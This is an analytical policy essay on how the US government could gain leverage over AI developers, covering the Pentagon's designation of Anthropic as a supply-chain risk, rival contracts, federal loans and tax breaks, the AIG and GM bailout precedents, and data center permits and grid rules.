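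Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deliberate, deceptive subversion and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". If the majority's reading stands, the government gains leverage over every AI supplier that wants to limit how the Pentagon uses its products.

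### Why the Pentagon's motive affects its leverage

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law, Bot Mutiny reported. The courts disagreed more directly about the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit majority pointed out that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a contract even though the company had campaigned for AI safety for years. Officials acted only after Amodei refused the "all lawful uses" term, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Henderson did not consider the government's motive because she had already concluded that the law did not authorize the designation.

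According to the majority, Anthropic could have avoided the designation by signing, but Lin doubted that. Government lawyers had told her that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what its contract allowed, and she took this as a concession that signing on February 27 would not have been enough. A company that believed signing would not be enough would have had much less reason to sign.

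The government punished Anthropic a day after the company refused the Pentagon's terms, which supports the majority. But the punishment included a ban at civilian agencies, which a dispute over military uses does not explain, and that supports Lin. Most likely, the refusal prompted the government to act, and anger at Anthropic's public statements made the response harsher. Other developers could conclude that they should either accept the Pentagon's terms or refuse them quietly.

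### The rehearing petition

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also objected that the Pentagon had used a one-sentence claim of urgency to skip the advance notice the law requires. The panel had called any such error harmless because Anthropic later received the evidence and responded, but did not change Hegseth's mind.

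Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. When Morse wrote on November 20, the court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Even if it does, appeals could continue for years.

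### How exclusion reaches other customers

The 2018 designation formally covers only Pentagon purchases and the work contractors do for the Pentagon. But a contractor may have thousands of employees who move between military and commercial projects, and it may be hard to prove that nobody used Claude on a military one. The simplest way to comply is to stop using Claude altogether. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider doing so, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

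Products that already contain Claude's work are another difficulty. A company that sold the military a program written partly with Claude has to decide whether it must rewrite the parts Claude wrote. Trade associations told Lin that their members had no clear guidance on such cases, and that some members had already ended contracts or frozen partnerships.

Companies with no defense work also reacted. One Anthropic partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for a project with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about staying, and investors raised similar concerns. Lin recorded all of these effects from the four weeks before her March order. They show how the government can pressure a company through private customers whose spending far exceeds the government's.

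The harm to a supplier from exclusion therefore depends more on how many of its other customers also want to work for the Pentagon than on how much the Pentagon spends with it. A large defense budget increases the number of such customers even if almost none of the money goes to AI.

### Anthropic's losses and its growth

Anthropic told Lin's court that the measures, if they all stood, would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. By September, it said the designation had already cost it billions, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This later claim is stronger, and the individual losses in Lin's ruling add up to far less than that.

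A crippling loss looks unlikely given the company's revenue. By the end of September, the company had taken in nearly double what commentators had projected for the whole year. Government lawyers used earlier signs of this growth to argue that the designation had done little harm.

Lin gave that argument little weight because her order had blocked most of the measures after less than four weeks. In April, the administration was still letting government employees and contractors use Claude, according to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*. The growth is therefore almost no evidence of what the full set of measures would have done, especially if cloud companies had obeyed Hegseth's announcement.

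It is better evidence about the 2018 designation, which stayed in force throughout. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic then grew faster than almost anyone expected. It could have grown even faster without the designation, but by the third quarter its problem was a shortage of computing power. A company with more demand than it can serve loses less money when some customers leave, because it can use the freed capacity for others.

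Anthropic's losses could still grow. Contractors had reason to delay dropping the company while the courts disagreed, but the September ruling gave them reason to go ahead. A slowdown in AI demand would also make lost customers harder to replace.

### Applying the bargaining test

The contract itself was too small to buy the two limits. Anthropic could replace its revenue within days at its 2026 rate of growth.

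The threatened exclusion was much larger. Suppose Anthropic expected to lose $3 billion of the $18 billion in revenue then projected for 2026, or about 17%, and that its value would fall in proportion. If its lawyers saw a 10% chance of the measures surviving in court, the expected loss was

*17% × 10% = 1.7% of the company's value.*

Refusing was then the better choice if giving up the limits would have reduced the company's value by more than 1.7%, for example because researchers left or customers trusted it less. At a 50% chance of survival, that threshold rises to about 8%. These probabilities are guesses, and they leave out the small risk of the company losing its cloud suppliers, which could have destroyed most of its value. A 2% chance of losing everything would raise the threshold by two percentage points.

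Amodei said publicly that the company could not accept the terms "in good conscience", and Anthropic told the court that abandoning the limits would contradict its founding purpose. These reasons are not financial, and a company that means them will refuse even when the expected loss is large. The financial calculation is more useful for predicting what other developers would do, since they may care less about these two limits and more about the money.

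Those developers now know more than Anthropic did in February. The broadest measures lasted less than four weeks, which makes such threats less frightening, but a narrower designation can survive for months and be upheld on appeal. If the full D.C. Circuit upholds the narrower designation, a company's lawyers would have to put the chance that a Pentagon exclusion survives at much higher than 10%.

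### What rival developers accepted

In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's. Together, the four contracts were worth up to $800 million, far less than any one of these companies was spending on data centers or computing. But hiring several suppliers made each one easier for the Pentagon to replace.

xAI agreed to "all lawful use" on classified systems shortly before the ultimatum to Anthropic expired. OpenAI announced its own classified agreement within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. The contract language that OpenAI published allows use "for all lawful purposes". It also bars the military from using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI announced an amendment against deliberate domestic surveillance of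 Americans.

OpenAI presented these terms as protecting limits much like Anthropic's. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a message to his staff that the news site The Information published. He was not a neutral judge, since Anthropic had just lost the government's business to OpenAI. But the two companies' positions on weapons do differ. OpenAI's limit depends on law and Pentagon policy, and the Pentagon can change its own policy. Anthropic wanted its limit to apply even if the law and the policy allowed more.

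Competition therefore gave the government leverage that its spending did not. Because replacements were available, Hegseth could threaten to drop Anthropic and still have a frontier model for the military, and rivals could win Anthropic's work by accepting the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI and xAI may have been willing to accept those terms partly because they never objected to these uses as strongly as Anthropic did, in which case the Pentagon found suppliers that agreed with it.

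Staff at rivals OpenAI and Google, however, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, in their personal capacities. A developer that accepts the Pentagon's terms may have to spend more to keep such employees, which would make further concessions more expensive.

The terms the Pentagon obtained were also narrow. "All lawful uses" governs what the military may do with a model it has bought, but gives officials no say over which models OpenAI trains or when it releases them to the public. A government veto over releases would affect a developer's entire business, so rivals would have much more reason to refuse it together.

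### The government's continued use of Claude

The Pentagon's threat was weaker because the government still wanted Anthropic's models. In his announcement, Hegseth required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Anthropic pointed out to the D.C. Circuit that the government was contradicting itself by demanding Claude for its own use while telling contractors that it was too dangerous for theirs.

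The need became more obvious in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. The company briefed several agencies before making the model available externally and later gave government partners access. Ten days after the announcement, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together. According to news reports that Anthropic submitted to Lin, NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had started to deploy Mythos. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was then defending its designation of Anthropic in court.

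Supporters of exclusion can fairly say the policy worked. The Pentagon replaced a supplier that rejected its terms with others that accepted them, and it won the first appeal. It needed no new appropriation to do this. The same treatment might put a smaller developer out of business if it had more defense customers and less money for lawyers.

But Anthropic did not give in. Its October petition still defended both limits, and a month later the company completed one of the largest share sales ever. All the concessions the Pentagon won from Anthropic came through negotiation, before Hegseth made his threats.

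A rival's model, like a public one, is a good substitute only for work that doesn't need the newest capabilities. With Mythos, Anthropic seemed clearly ahead in a capability the military urgently needed. The Pentagon could pay rivals to catch up, but until they did, it would lose the capability it most wanted if it excluded Anthropic.

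## Loans, tax breaks and rescues

Step 3 of the erosion argument is that direct funding is the only financial instrument that matters. The government can also buy shares and award contracts, but it has to fund the full price of both. Congress can support a large loan or guarantee with a small appropriation. The Congressional Budget Office's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027* projects $1.9 trillion of new federal loans and guarantees in that fiscal year, more than twice what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend in 2026. Most of this credit backs mortgages and student loans, but the total shows that federal credit can reach the scale of private AI spending.

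### How a loan guarantee works

In a loan guarantee, a private lender provides the money and the government promises to repay it if the borrower doesn't. The lender takes less risk, so it generally charges a lower interest rate (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In a direct loan, the government lends the money itself. The federal budget treats the two in much the same way, recording the expected lifetime cost when an agency makes the commitment and leaving out the amount the government expects to get back.

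The largest part of that cost is usually the expected loss:

*expected loss = loan × default rate × (1 − recovery rate).*

Suppose the government guarantees a $10 billion loan for a data center. It expects a 20% chance of default and thinks it could recover half the money by selling the building and the chips. The expected loss is $10 billion × 20% × 50%, or $1 billion. If the borrower pays $300 million in fees, Congress has to appropriate only about $700 million. Recovering half may be optimistic, because chips lose value quickly and would lose more if demand for computing had collapsed. If the government recovered only 20%, the expected loss would be $1.6 billion.

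The Office of Management and Budget's *Federal Credit Supplement* (2026) gives the rates that agencies assume for real programs.

| Direct loans in fiscal 2026 | Default rate | Recovery rate | Budget cost per $100 lent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department, energy infrastructure | 7.9% | 80% | −$3.92 |
| Energy Department, innovative technology | 24.8% | 55% | $0.00 |
| Commerce Department, chip factories | 21.1% | 45% | $3.10 |
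| Defense Department, Office of Strategic Capital | 33.9% | 45% | $9.97 |

The budget cost is lower than the expected loss mainly because borrowers pay a higher interest rate than the government pays on its own borrowing. Officials expect the government to make a profit on the energy infrastructure loans.

At the defense program's rate, the $46 billion the administration requested for its AI arsenal would support about $460 billion of loans, or 63% of what the four cloud companies plan to spend in 2026. Step 1 is therefore much weaker for credit than for grants, although Congress would have to pass a law making AI developers eligible.

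But the budget cost leaves out market risk, the danger that many loans will fail together in a bad economy. Private lenders charge extra for this risk. The Energy Department plans to lend $76 billion in fiscal 2027 through the two programs in the table. The cost in the budget is about $0.2 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates it at $7.1 billion at market prices.

The higher figure, $7.1 billion, also roughly shows what borrowers gain, because it measures how much better the government's terms are than a private lender's. Under the bargaining test, a borrower that could get a private loan would give up something worth at most its share of that amount, however large the government loan.

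### Energy loans for data centers

The July 2025 tax law kept the energy infrastructure program's $250 billion ceiling and appropriated $1 billion to run the program and cover its losses, according to the National Law Review. The earlier version had $5 billion and the same ceiling (Holland & Knight, 2025). Because $1 billion is only 0.4% of $250 billion, the department can use most of its authority only if it lends mainly to safe borrowers.

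The Department of Energy's loan office has a good record so far. By February 2026, it had lost about 2% of the $50.9 billion it had paid out since 2005, according to the department's *Unleashing American Energy Infrastructure & Innovation*. The department's *Energy Dominance Financing FY 2027 Congressional Justification* projected that new energy infrastructure loans would grow from $36 billion in fiscal 2026 to $70 billion in fiscal 2027.

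Three recent loans have a clear connection to data centers:

- In November 2025, Constellation Energy borrowed $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy power from it for 20 years (Dabbs (2025), in *DOE loans Constellation $1B to reopen Three Mile Island*).
- In July 2026, the department approved $3.26 billion for about 100 transmission projects in Texas (Patteson (2026), in *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid*).
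- In September 2026, NextEra Energy borrowed up to $1.9 billion to restart the Duane Arnold reactor in Iowa, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Closes $1.9 Billion Loan to Restart Duane Arnold Nuclear Plant* (2026). Google has a 25-year contract for much of its power.

Together they total about $6.2 billion, less than 1% of the four cloud companies' planned spending. A broader count would include the $26.5 billion package for Southern Company, whose Georgia utility expects most of its new demand to come from data centers. That brings the total to about $33 billion, though households and ordinary businesses will use much of the electricity.

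The published conditions are about energy and repayment. Borrowers must show a reasonable prospect of repaying, and the restarted reactors need approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Utilities that have borrowed $30 billion are passing more than $8 billion in savings to their customers, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Dominance Financing Office Celebrates One Year* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the full terms of the Constellation loan are not public. But Constellation is a power company, so a condition on Microsoft's AI models would need Microsoft's agreement.

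Microsoft would have little reason to agree. If the federal loan costs Constellation 1.5 percentage points less than private debt, it saves $15 million a year. Even if Constellation passed all of that on to Microsoft, it would be tiny compared with the $170 billion Microsoft plans to spend on capital projects. According to its *EDF Project*, the Department of Energy completed this loan unusually quickly because Constellation was a strong borrower. Strong borrowers are the safest for taxpayers, but they can also borrow elsewhere. To gain leverage from lending, officials would have to lend to weaker companies and accept larger losses.

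### Tax write-offs without conditions

The same 2025 law gives AI companies much more money through the tax system, by letting them deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they start using it. Normally, a company spreads the cost of a server over six tax years. The previous law would have let it deduct 20% of the cost immediately in 2026, and none of it immediately from 2027 on.

For a profitable company that buys $100 billion of servers in 2026, the deduction reduces that year's tax by $21 billion at the 21% corporate rate. Under the previous law, the first-year reduction would have been about $7.6 billion. The company keeps an extra $13.4 billion in 2026 but pays it back over the next five years because it has smaller deductions left. The tax break works like an interest-free loan, worth about $1.4 billion at an interest rate of 5%.

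The Congressional Research Service projects nearly $600 billion of US spending in 2026. If 65% of that goes to equipment, as at Alphabet, and the buyers have enough taxable profit, the industry would keep about $52 billion more that year than under the previous law. This is more than the entire AI arsenal request. The lasting gain would be about $5 billion.

Most of the tax savings go to the cloud companies, which own the machines and make the profits. A developer with large losses, such as OpenAI, has no current tax bill to reduce. It benefits only if its suppliers charge less or if it makes enough profit later to use the deductions.

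A company gets the deduction for buying and using the equipment, regardless of which models it trains or releases. Refusing a government review doesn't reduce the deduction, so the deduction gives the company no reason to accept one. Officials could threaten to take the deduction away, but Congress would have to change the law.

Congress could make the deduction conditional. A company must repay the chip-factory tax credit, for example, if it greatly expands its chip production in China within ten years. For AI, Congress would have to define which companies the condition covers, name an agency to certify their compliance, and set the tax they would owe if they broke the rules. The condition would also need to cover rented computers, or a cloud company could claim the deduction while its customers ignored the rules.

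In the earlier example, a 60-day release review cost a developer $450 million a year. A company that bought $100 billion of equipment every year would accept that cost to keep a tax break worth $1.4 billion. A company that bought $20 billion would gain only about $270 million from the tax break and would refuse the review. Because the benefit grows with equipment purchases, a conditional write-off would work best on the largest cloud companies, which the government's grants and contracts influence least.

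A Congress willing to do this could also require the review directly. One reason to use the tax code instead is that a tax change can pass the Senate through reconciliation. However, senators can object to parts of a reconciliation bill that affect the budget only incidentally, and a safety review might not survive that objection.

### OpenAI and the federal backstop

In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for a much larger tax break, an extension of the 35% chip-factory credit to AI data centers and servers. On the $390 billion of equipment in the estimate above, this would cost the government about $137 billion a year. Private investors don't offer anything comparable, so Congress could win serious concessions by attaching conditions to a credit of this size.

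On November 5, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that the government should "backstop" the financing of AI infrastructure. She said a guarantee would lower the cost of borrowing and let companies take on more debt for each dollar of their own money, according to KTVZ. For example, if a guarantee led lenders to finance 90% of a $10 billion data center instead of 60%, the developer would need $1 billion of its own money instead of $4 billion.

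Friar withdrew the suggestion that night. "I used the word 'backstop' and it muddied the point," she wrote in a post quoted in Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the next day that the company did not want guarantees for its data centers, though it had discussed guarantees for American chip factories.

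David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout because other frontier developers would replace one that failed. Officials then said they were not considering a backstop, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the White House to ask about any plans to prop up AI companies (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). In a January 2026 letter, she accused OpenAI of "privatizing profits" while looking for ways to pass the cost of failure to the public (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, 2026). She supported guarantees for critical industries in general but objected to the terms.

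In July 2026, OpenAI's supplier Nvidia was in talks to guarantee $250 billion of debt for an OpenAI data center campus in Ohio and to provide $350 billion of chip financing, according to Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*. At the defense loan program's rate, a federal guarantee of the same debt would have cost about $25 billion. If Nvidia guarantees the debt in return for chip sales, OpenAI does not need to accept government conditions.

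But a fall in demand for AI would hurt OpenAI's revenue and Nvidia's chip sales at the same time, so Nvidia's guarantee would be weakest when OpenAI needed it most. A federal guarantee would not have this weakness, because the Treasury can still borrow in a crash.

### What the government got from AIG and General Motors

The insurance company AIG ran out of private lenders in September 2008. It had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage investments, and it owed them more and more cash as those investments fell in value. The Federal Reserve asked two large banks to arrange a private loan, but they could not. On September 16, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Fed offered to lend AIG up to $85 billion at a high interest rate in exchange for 79.9% of the company. AIG's board accepted that evening.

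The government replaced AIG's chief executive at once and later limited executives' pay. It put its shares in a trust with three independent trustees, partly to keep officials out of the company's ordinary business. Despite public anger, it did not stop AIG from paying about $165 million in bonuses in March 2009, because the company had promised them in contracts before the rescue. Total federal commitments to AIG reached about $182 billion. The government sold its last shares in 2012 and made a profit of about $23 billion.

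General Motors (GM) was running out of cash in December 2008, and the Bush administration gave it emergency loans. In March 2009, the Obama administration rejected the company's recovery plan, made its chief executive resign and gave it 60 days to write a tougher plan. GM went through bankruptcy that summer and dropped four of its eight American brands. The government invested about $50 billion in all, received 61% of the new company and lost about $10.5 billion.

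Officials could have gone further at GM. They helped choose the new chairman and directors, but said they would leave daily management to the company and vote only on directors and major corporate events. They didn't want to design cars, and they wanted to sell the shares as soon as they could. A government that took over an AI developer to control its releases would have to make decisions about individual products, which officials avoided at GM.

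In both cases, the government gained so much because the companies couldn't raise the money elsewhere. It got 61% of GM for $50 billion in 2009, while 51% of Anthropic would have cost about $801 billion in December 2026. The government's leverage also weakened as markets recovered. Ten large banks that had taken federal money in 2008 repaid $68 billion of it in June 2009, partly to escape limits on pay.

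### Which AI companies could need a rescue

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are unlikely to need a government rescue. They have large profits from other businesses and could build less. Amazon, for example, could bring its free cash flow back to about zero by cutting its planned capital expenditure by a fifth. Long-term purchase commitments would make deep cuts harder, but the companies could probably still borrow after a fall in AI shares.

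Anthropic also looks financially safe for some time, unless its revenue falls far short of its commitments. The cash it held before its listing and the money it raised in November total almost $250 billion, enough to pay for about six years of computing at its third-quarter rate of spending.

OpenAI is the most financially exposed of the leading developers. At its third-quarter rate of loss, the $122 billion it raised early in 2026 would last less than three years. Cloud companies that borrow heavily to build data centers for OpenAI could fail if it does. Rescuing one of these cloud companies would give the government a say over computing power, but only indirect influence over models.

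A developer in financial trouble might have alternatives to federal help. Microsoft could offer to increase its stake in OpenAI, or a rival could buy OpenAI's models and hire its researchers. The government would have the kind of power it had over AIG only if the likely buyers were short of money too.

Even then, the government might acquire less than it expected, because AI researchers, unlike GM's factories, can leave the day a rescue is announced. Officials would probably have to pay them to stay, as AIG did with its staff, and those payments would be unpopular.

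A rescue of an AI developer would most likely need a new law. After the 2008 AIG rescue, Congress restricted the Fed's emergency lending to programs open to many borrowers, so the Fed can no longer design a loan for one failing company. The money for GM came from a $700 billion fund that Congress had created for the financial crisis, and the Energy Department's loan authority covers energy projects.

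Some writers already oppose such a law. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, urges policymakers to prepare to resist demands for help if the AI boom collapses. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, argue that Democrats could build a lasting majority after a crash, but only if they refuse to bail out the industry.

### Fear of a wider crash

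Opponents of a rescue could strengthen the government's position if one took place, because a company accepts hard conditions only if it believes that officials might let it fail. Suppose a rescue is worth $100 billion to a developer's owners and the government's conditions would cost them $20 billion, so accepting leaves them with $80 billion. If they see a 90% chance that the government will give in and rescue them without conditions, refusing is worth $90 billion on average, so they refuse. They accept only if they put that chance below 80%.

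The AIG rescue shows how the government can have leverage before a rescue and lose it afterwards. AIG's directors had just watched the government let Lehman fail, so they had good reason to take the Fed's terms. Two months later, the New York Fed asked eight of the banks that AIG owed money to accept less than the full amount. Seven refused, and the eighth offered a 2% discount if the others did the same. The banks knew that the government would not let AIG default after spending so much to save it. They received full value on about $62 billion of contracts.

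Sacks has said that other developers would replace a failed one, which makes a refusal to rescue OpenAI believable if it alone gets into trouble. A refusal would be much less believable if several developers and their cloud suppliers were failing together, and banks and pension funds stood to lose money on data center debt. A general crash would take away the companies' private alternatives to government money, which would increase the government's leverage, but it would also make officials more afraid to refuse a rescue.

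GM's bankruptcy suggests a way around this problem. The old shareholders lost almost everything while the factories kept running under new owners, so officials could threaten the shareholders without threatening the wider economy. They could treat an AI developer the same way, by paying to keep its computers and services running in bankruptcy while they settled conditions with its next owners. They would have to set those conditions before committing most of the money, since the banks' refusal at AIG came after the government had paid.

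## Permits, sites, electricity and chip licenses

According to steps 5 and 6 of the erosion argument, the government's leverage must come from powers that don't depend on appropriations, such as those over permits and electricity. An official can refuse a permit without money from Congress, and a company with $100 billion in the bank still needs land, power and approvals before it can run a data center. But towns, states and utilities employ most of the people who can refuse these, and the laws they apply cover things like smoke, wetlands and electricity bills.

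### One data center from site to operation

Suppose a company wants to build a 500-megawatt data center on private farmland in Ohio. At full power, it would use about as much electricity as 400,000 homes. The times below are rough ranges, and several steps can happen at the same time.

| Step | Who can refuse | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City, county or township | Several months to more than a year |
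| Building on wetlands or streams | US Army Corps of Engineers and the state environmental agency | Weeks or months for small effects, a year or more for large ones |
| Air permit for backup generators | State environmental agency, under federal standards | 6 to 18 months |
| Grid connection | Local utility and regional grid operator | 1 to 7 years |
| New gas plant, if the site needs one | State siting board and air regulators | 3 to 7 years, including the wait for turbines |
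| Chips | The supplier | Several months to more than a year |

The wetlands permit is the only one a federal agency decides directly, and the company can often avoid a long review. The Army Corps of Engineers has a general permit for commercial projects that destroy no more than half an acre of protected waters, so the company can redraw its plans to stay under the limit. The National Environmental Policy Act, which can require years of study, covers federal decisions and federally funded projects, so it does not usually apply to a private building on private land.

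Data centers often have to wait for a grid connection before they can open. In March 2023, the utility AEP Ohio stopped signing up new data centers in central Ohio for more than two years because its lines could not serve them all. In July 2025, state regulators approved new terms that make large data centers pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. Requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many had been speculative.

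In that case, a utility and a state commission changed the plans of some of the richest companies in the world without spending public money. The condition protected other customers from paying for unused power lines, but it did not affect which AI models the companies trained.

### Refusals by towns and states

Local opposition to data centers has grown quickly. Data Center Watch, which tracks it, counted $98 billion of projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. Madison, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium in January 2026. In April, Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on large data centers, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

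States have also imposed conditions. A 2025 Texas law requires large users connecting after 2025 to have equipment that lets the grid operator cut their power in an emergency. Texas and Ohio both imposed their conditions to protect other electricity customers.

A local refusal may change a project's design without stopping it. In August 2025, the city council in Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a plan to annex land for Project Blue, a proposed data center. Annexation would have given the project city water. The developer kept the site, outside the city, and switched to a cooling system that needs much less water. In December, state regulators approved the project's electricity contract.

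A governor who wanted influence over AI models would face the same problem on a larger scale, because a company can build elsewhere. States compete for data centers with tax breaks, and a state that demanded a review of model releases could lose the investment without affecting the model. The demand would work better if many states made it together, or if the company urgently needed a particular site.

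### The federal proceeding on grid connections

In October 2025, the Energy Department asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, to set federal rules standardizing grid connections for users of 20 megawatts or more. The department asserted that FERC has jurisdiction over large users that connect directly to the interstate grid, according to the law firm White & Case.

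FERC responded on June 18, 2026, by ordering the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify their existing rules or propose new ones within 60 days. It listed five subjects for reform, including faster studies, clearer transmission costs, and new services for users that can reduce their demand when the grid is short of power. The orders did not change any grid operator's rules, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*.

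FERC claimed exclusive authority over the interstate transmission service that large users need, including the studies that determine which grid upgrades are necessary. States kept control over retail electricity sales, which companies may make them, and where and how data centers are built (Troutman Energy Report's *FERC orders regional grid operators to justify or reform tariff provisions* (2026)). FERC put off deciding how far its authority over large users extends. Energy analysts told Bloomberg Law that the delay protected it from lawsuits for now (*Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026)). The orders also exclude most of Texas, a fast-growing center of the industry, because its grid is outside federal jurisdiction, according to the trade magazine ENR.

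The largest of the six operators is PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Ohio and Virginia. It wanted to be able to cut power to large users that had not arranged enough new generation to match their demand. In October, FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland (2026), *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). On November 16, the grid operators filed new proposals. PJM proposed to study large users and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland (2026), *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). FERC had not yet decided whether to accept the proposals.

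The October ruling suggests that it would be difficult to use the grid to influence AI models. FERC's main job is to ensure that rates and terms are just and reasonable and do not discriminate unfairly between customers. PJM's plan distinguished between users that bring new generation and users that don't, a difference that has a real effect on the grid. A rule that connected only developers that let officials review their models would treat customers differently for a reason unrelated to electricity, so it would be much harder to defend.

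The proceeding was also meant to help the companies. FERC presented it as a way to deliver "speed-to-power" and win the global AI race. The White House did seek something in return. In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others signed a pledge to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades their data centers need. The pledge could cost them a lot of money, but it gives officials no say over their models.

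### Two presidential orders on federal sites

The government has more freedom when it owns the land, because it can negotiate a lease like any other landlord. Presidents Biden and Trump both ordered agencies to offer federal land for AI data centers, but asked for very different things in return.

| Subject | Biden's order, January 2025 | Trump's order, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Land | At least three sites each from the Defense and Energy Departments | Suitable land from the Interior, Energy and Defense Departments |
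| Electricity | Enough new clean power to match the data center's use | No clean power requirement; support for gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment |
| Money | Developers pay the full cost | Large projects may receive loans, grants or tax incentives |
| Labor and chips | High labor standards and a plan to use some American-made chips | No similar conditions |
| AI models | Security measures, and work with the government's AI Safety Institute to assess national security risks | No similar conditions |

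Biden's order came closest to linking a site to the models a company develops there, but it would have given officials only information about the models, with no power to stop a release. A company could also have avoided the condition by training its models at a private site.

Nobody can tell whether the condition would have changed what developers did, because Trump revoked the order after six months, before any company had signed a lease under it. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed in August 2024 to give the AI Safety Institute early access to their models, so the condition would have required little change from them and would have tested the government's leverage much less than a veto over releases.

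The July order also told agencies to speed up environmental permits and to presume that a project needs no federal environmental review if federal financing covers less than half its cost. An agency could therefore lend a company several billion dollars for a large campus without gaining the power to delay it.

The Energy Department chose four sites in July 2025: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky, and Savannah River in South Carolina. In March 2026, it announced a much larger project at a former uranium enrichment plant near Portsmouth, Ohio. SB Energy, a company owned by SoftBank, plans to build up to 10 gigawatts of data centers there, with new gas plants to power them. The department said the project would add generation without raising other customers' bills.

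Federal leases could still give the government leverage. If the best remaining sites for a 10-gigawatt campus are on federal land, a future administration could ask for model reviews in new leases. Leases last for decades, so the government could enforce the condition long after construction. But an administration would have to value the reviews more than fast construction, and it could not easily add the condition to existing leases.

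### What officials may lawfully ask for

An agency has only the powers that Congress gave it. The Army Corps can require a company to restore wetlands because the Clean Water Act protects waters. If the Corps refused a permit because the company would not delay an AI model, a court would probably set the decision aside, since judges reject agency decisions that rely on factors Congress did not intend the agency to consider.

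Local governments face a similar limit. In a series of cases starting with *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* in 1987, the Supreme Court held that officials who demand land in exchange for a building permit must show that the demand is closely connected to the harm the project would cause and roughly proportional to it. In 2013, the Court extended the rule to demands for money.

These cases concern demands for land or money, so they would not directly settle whether a town could require a release review. But the company could argue that zoning law gives a town no power over software used worldwide. It could also raise the First Amendment if officials seemed to be punishing its public statements, as Judge Lin found in the Anthropic case.

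Some conditions related to models could survive. A military base could require a tenant to protect its models from theft, because a break-in might endanger the base as well as the company. Congress could also pass a law linking large grid connections to safety reviews, but, as with shares and tax breaks, it could just as well require the reviews directly.

Officials sometimes get around legal limits by making informal deals. In April 2025, the Interior Department halted construction of Empire Wind, a wind farm off New York that already had its federal permits. Its Norwegian developer, Equinor, estimated that the stoppage was costing it about $50 million a week. The department lifted the order a month later, and the interior secretary praised New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, for being willing to consider new gas pipelines. Hochul denied making a deal. In November, the state approved a pipeline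 it had previously rejected.

If there was a deal, a threat to one project helped win a concession on a very different one. But Equinor was building on the federal seabed and couldn't move a partly finished wind farm, whereas a data center on private land in Ohio doesn't need a federal lease. Courts can also shorten a stoppage. The administration halted Empire Wind and four other wind farms in December 2025, and a judge let work on Empire Wind resume in January.

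### How much a delay is worth

A permit is a one-time decision, while a release review affects every new model. The earlier example of a $10 billion data center shows why this matters. The center would earn $1.5 billion a year before interest, and the 60-day review would cost the developer $450 million a year. Suppose the building is finished, but officials can hold up its grid connection for a year unless the developer accepts the review. The delay would cost $1.5 billion, the same as

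*$1.5 billion ÷ $450 million a year ≈ 3.3 years of reviews.*

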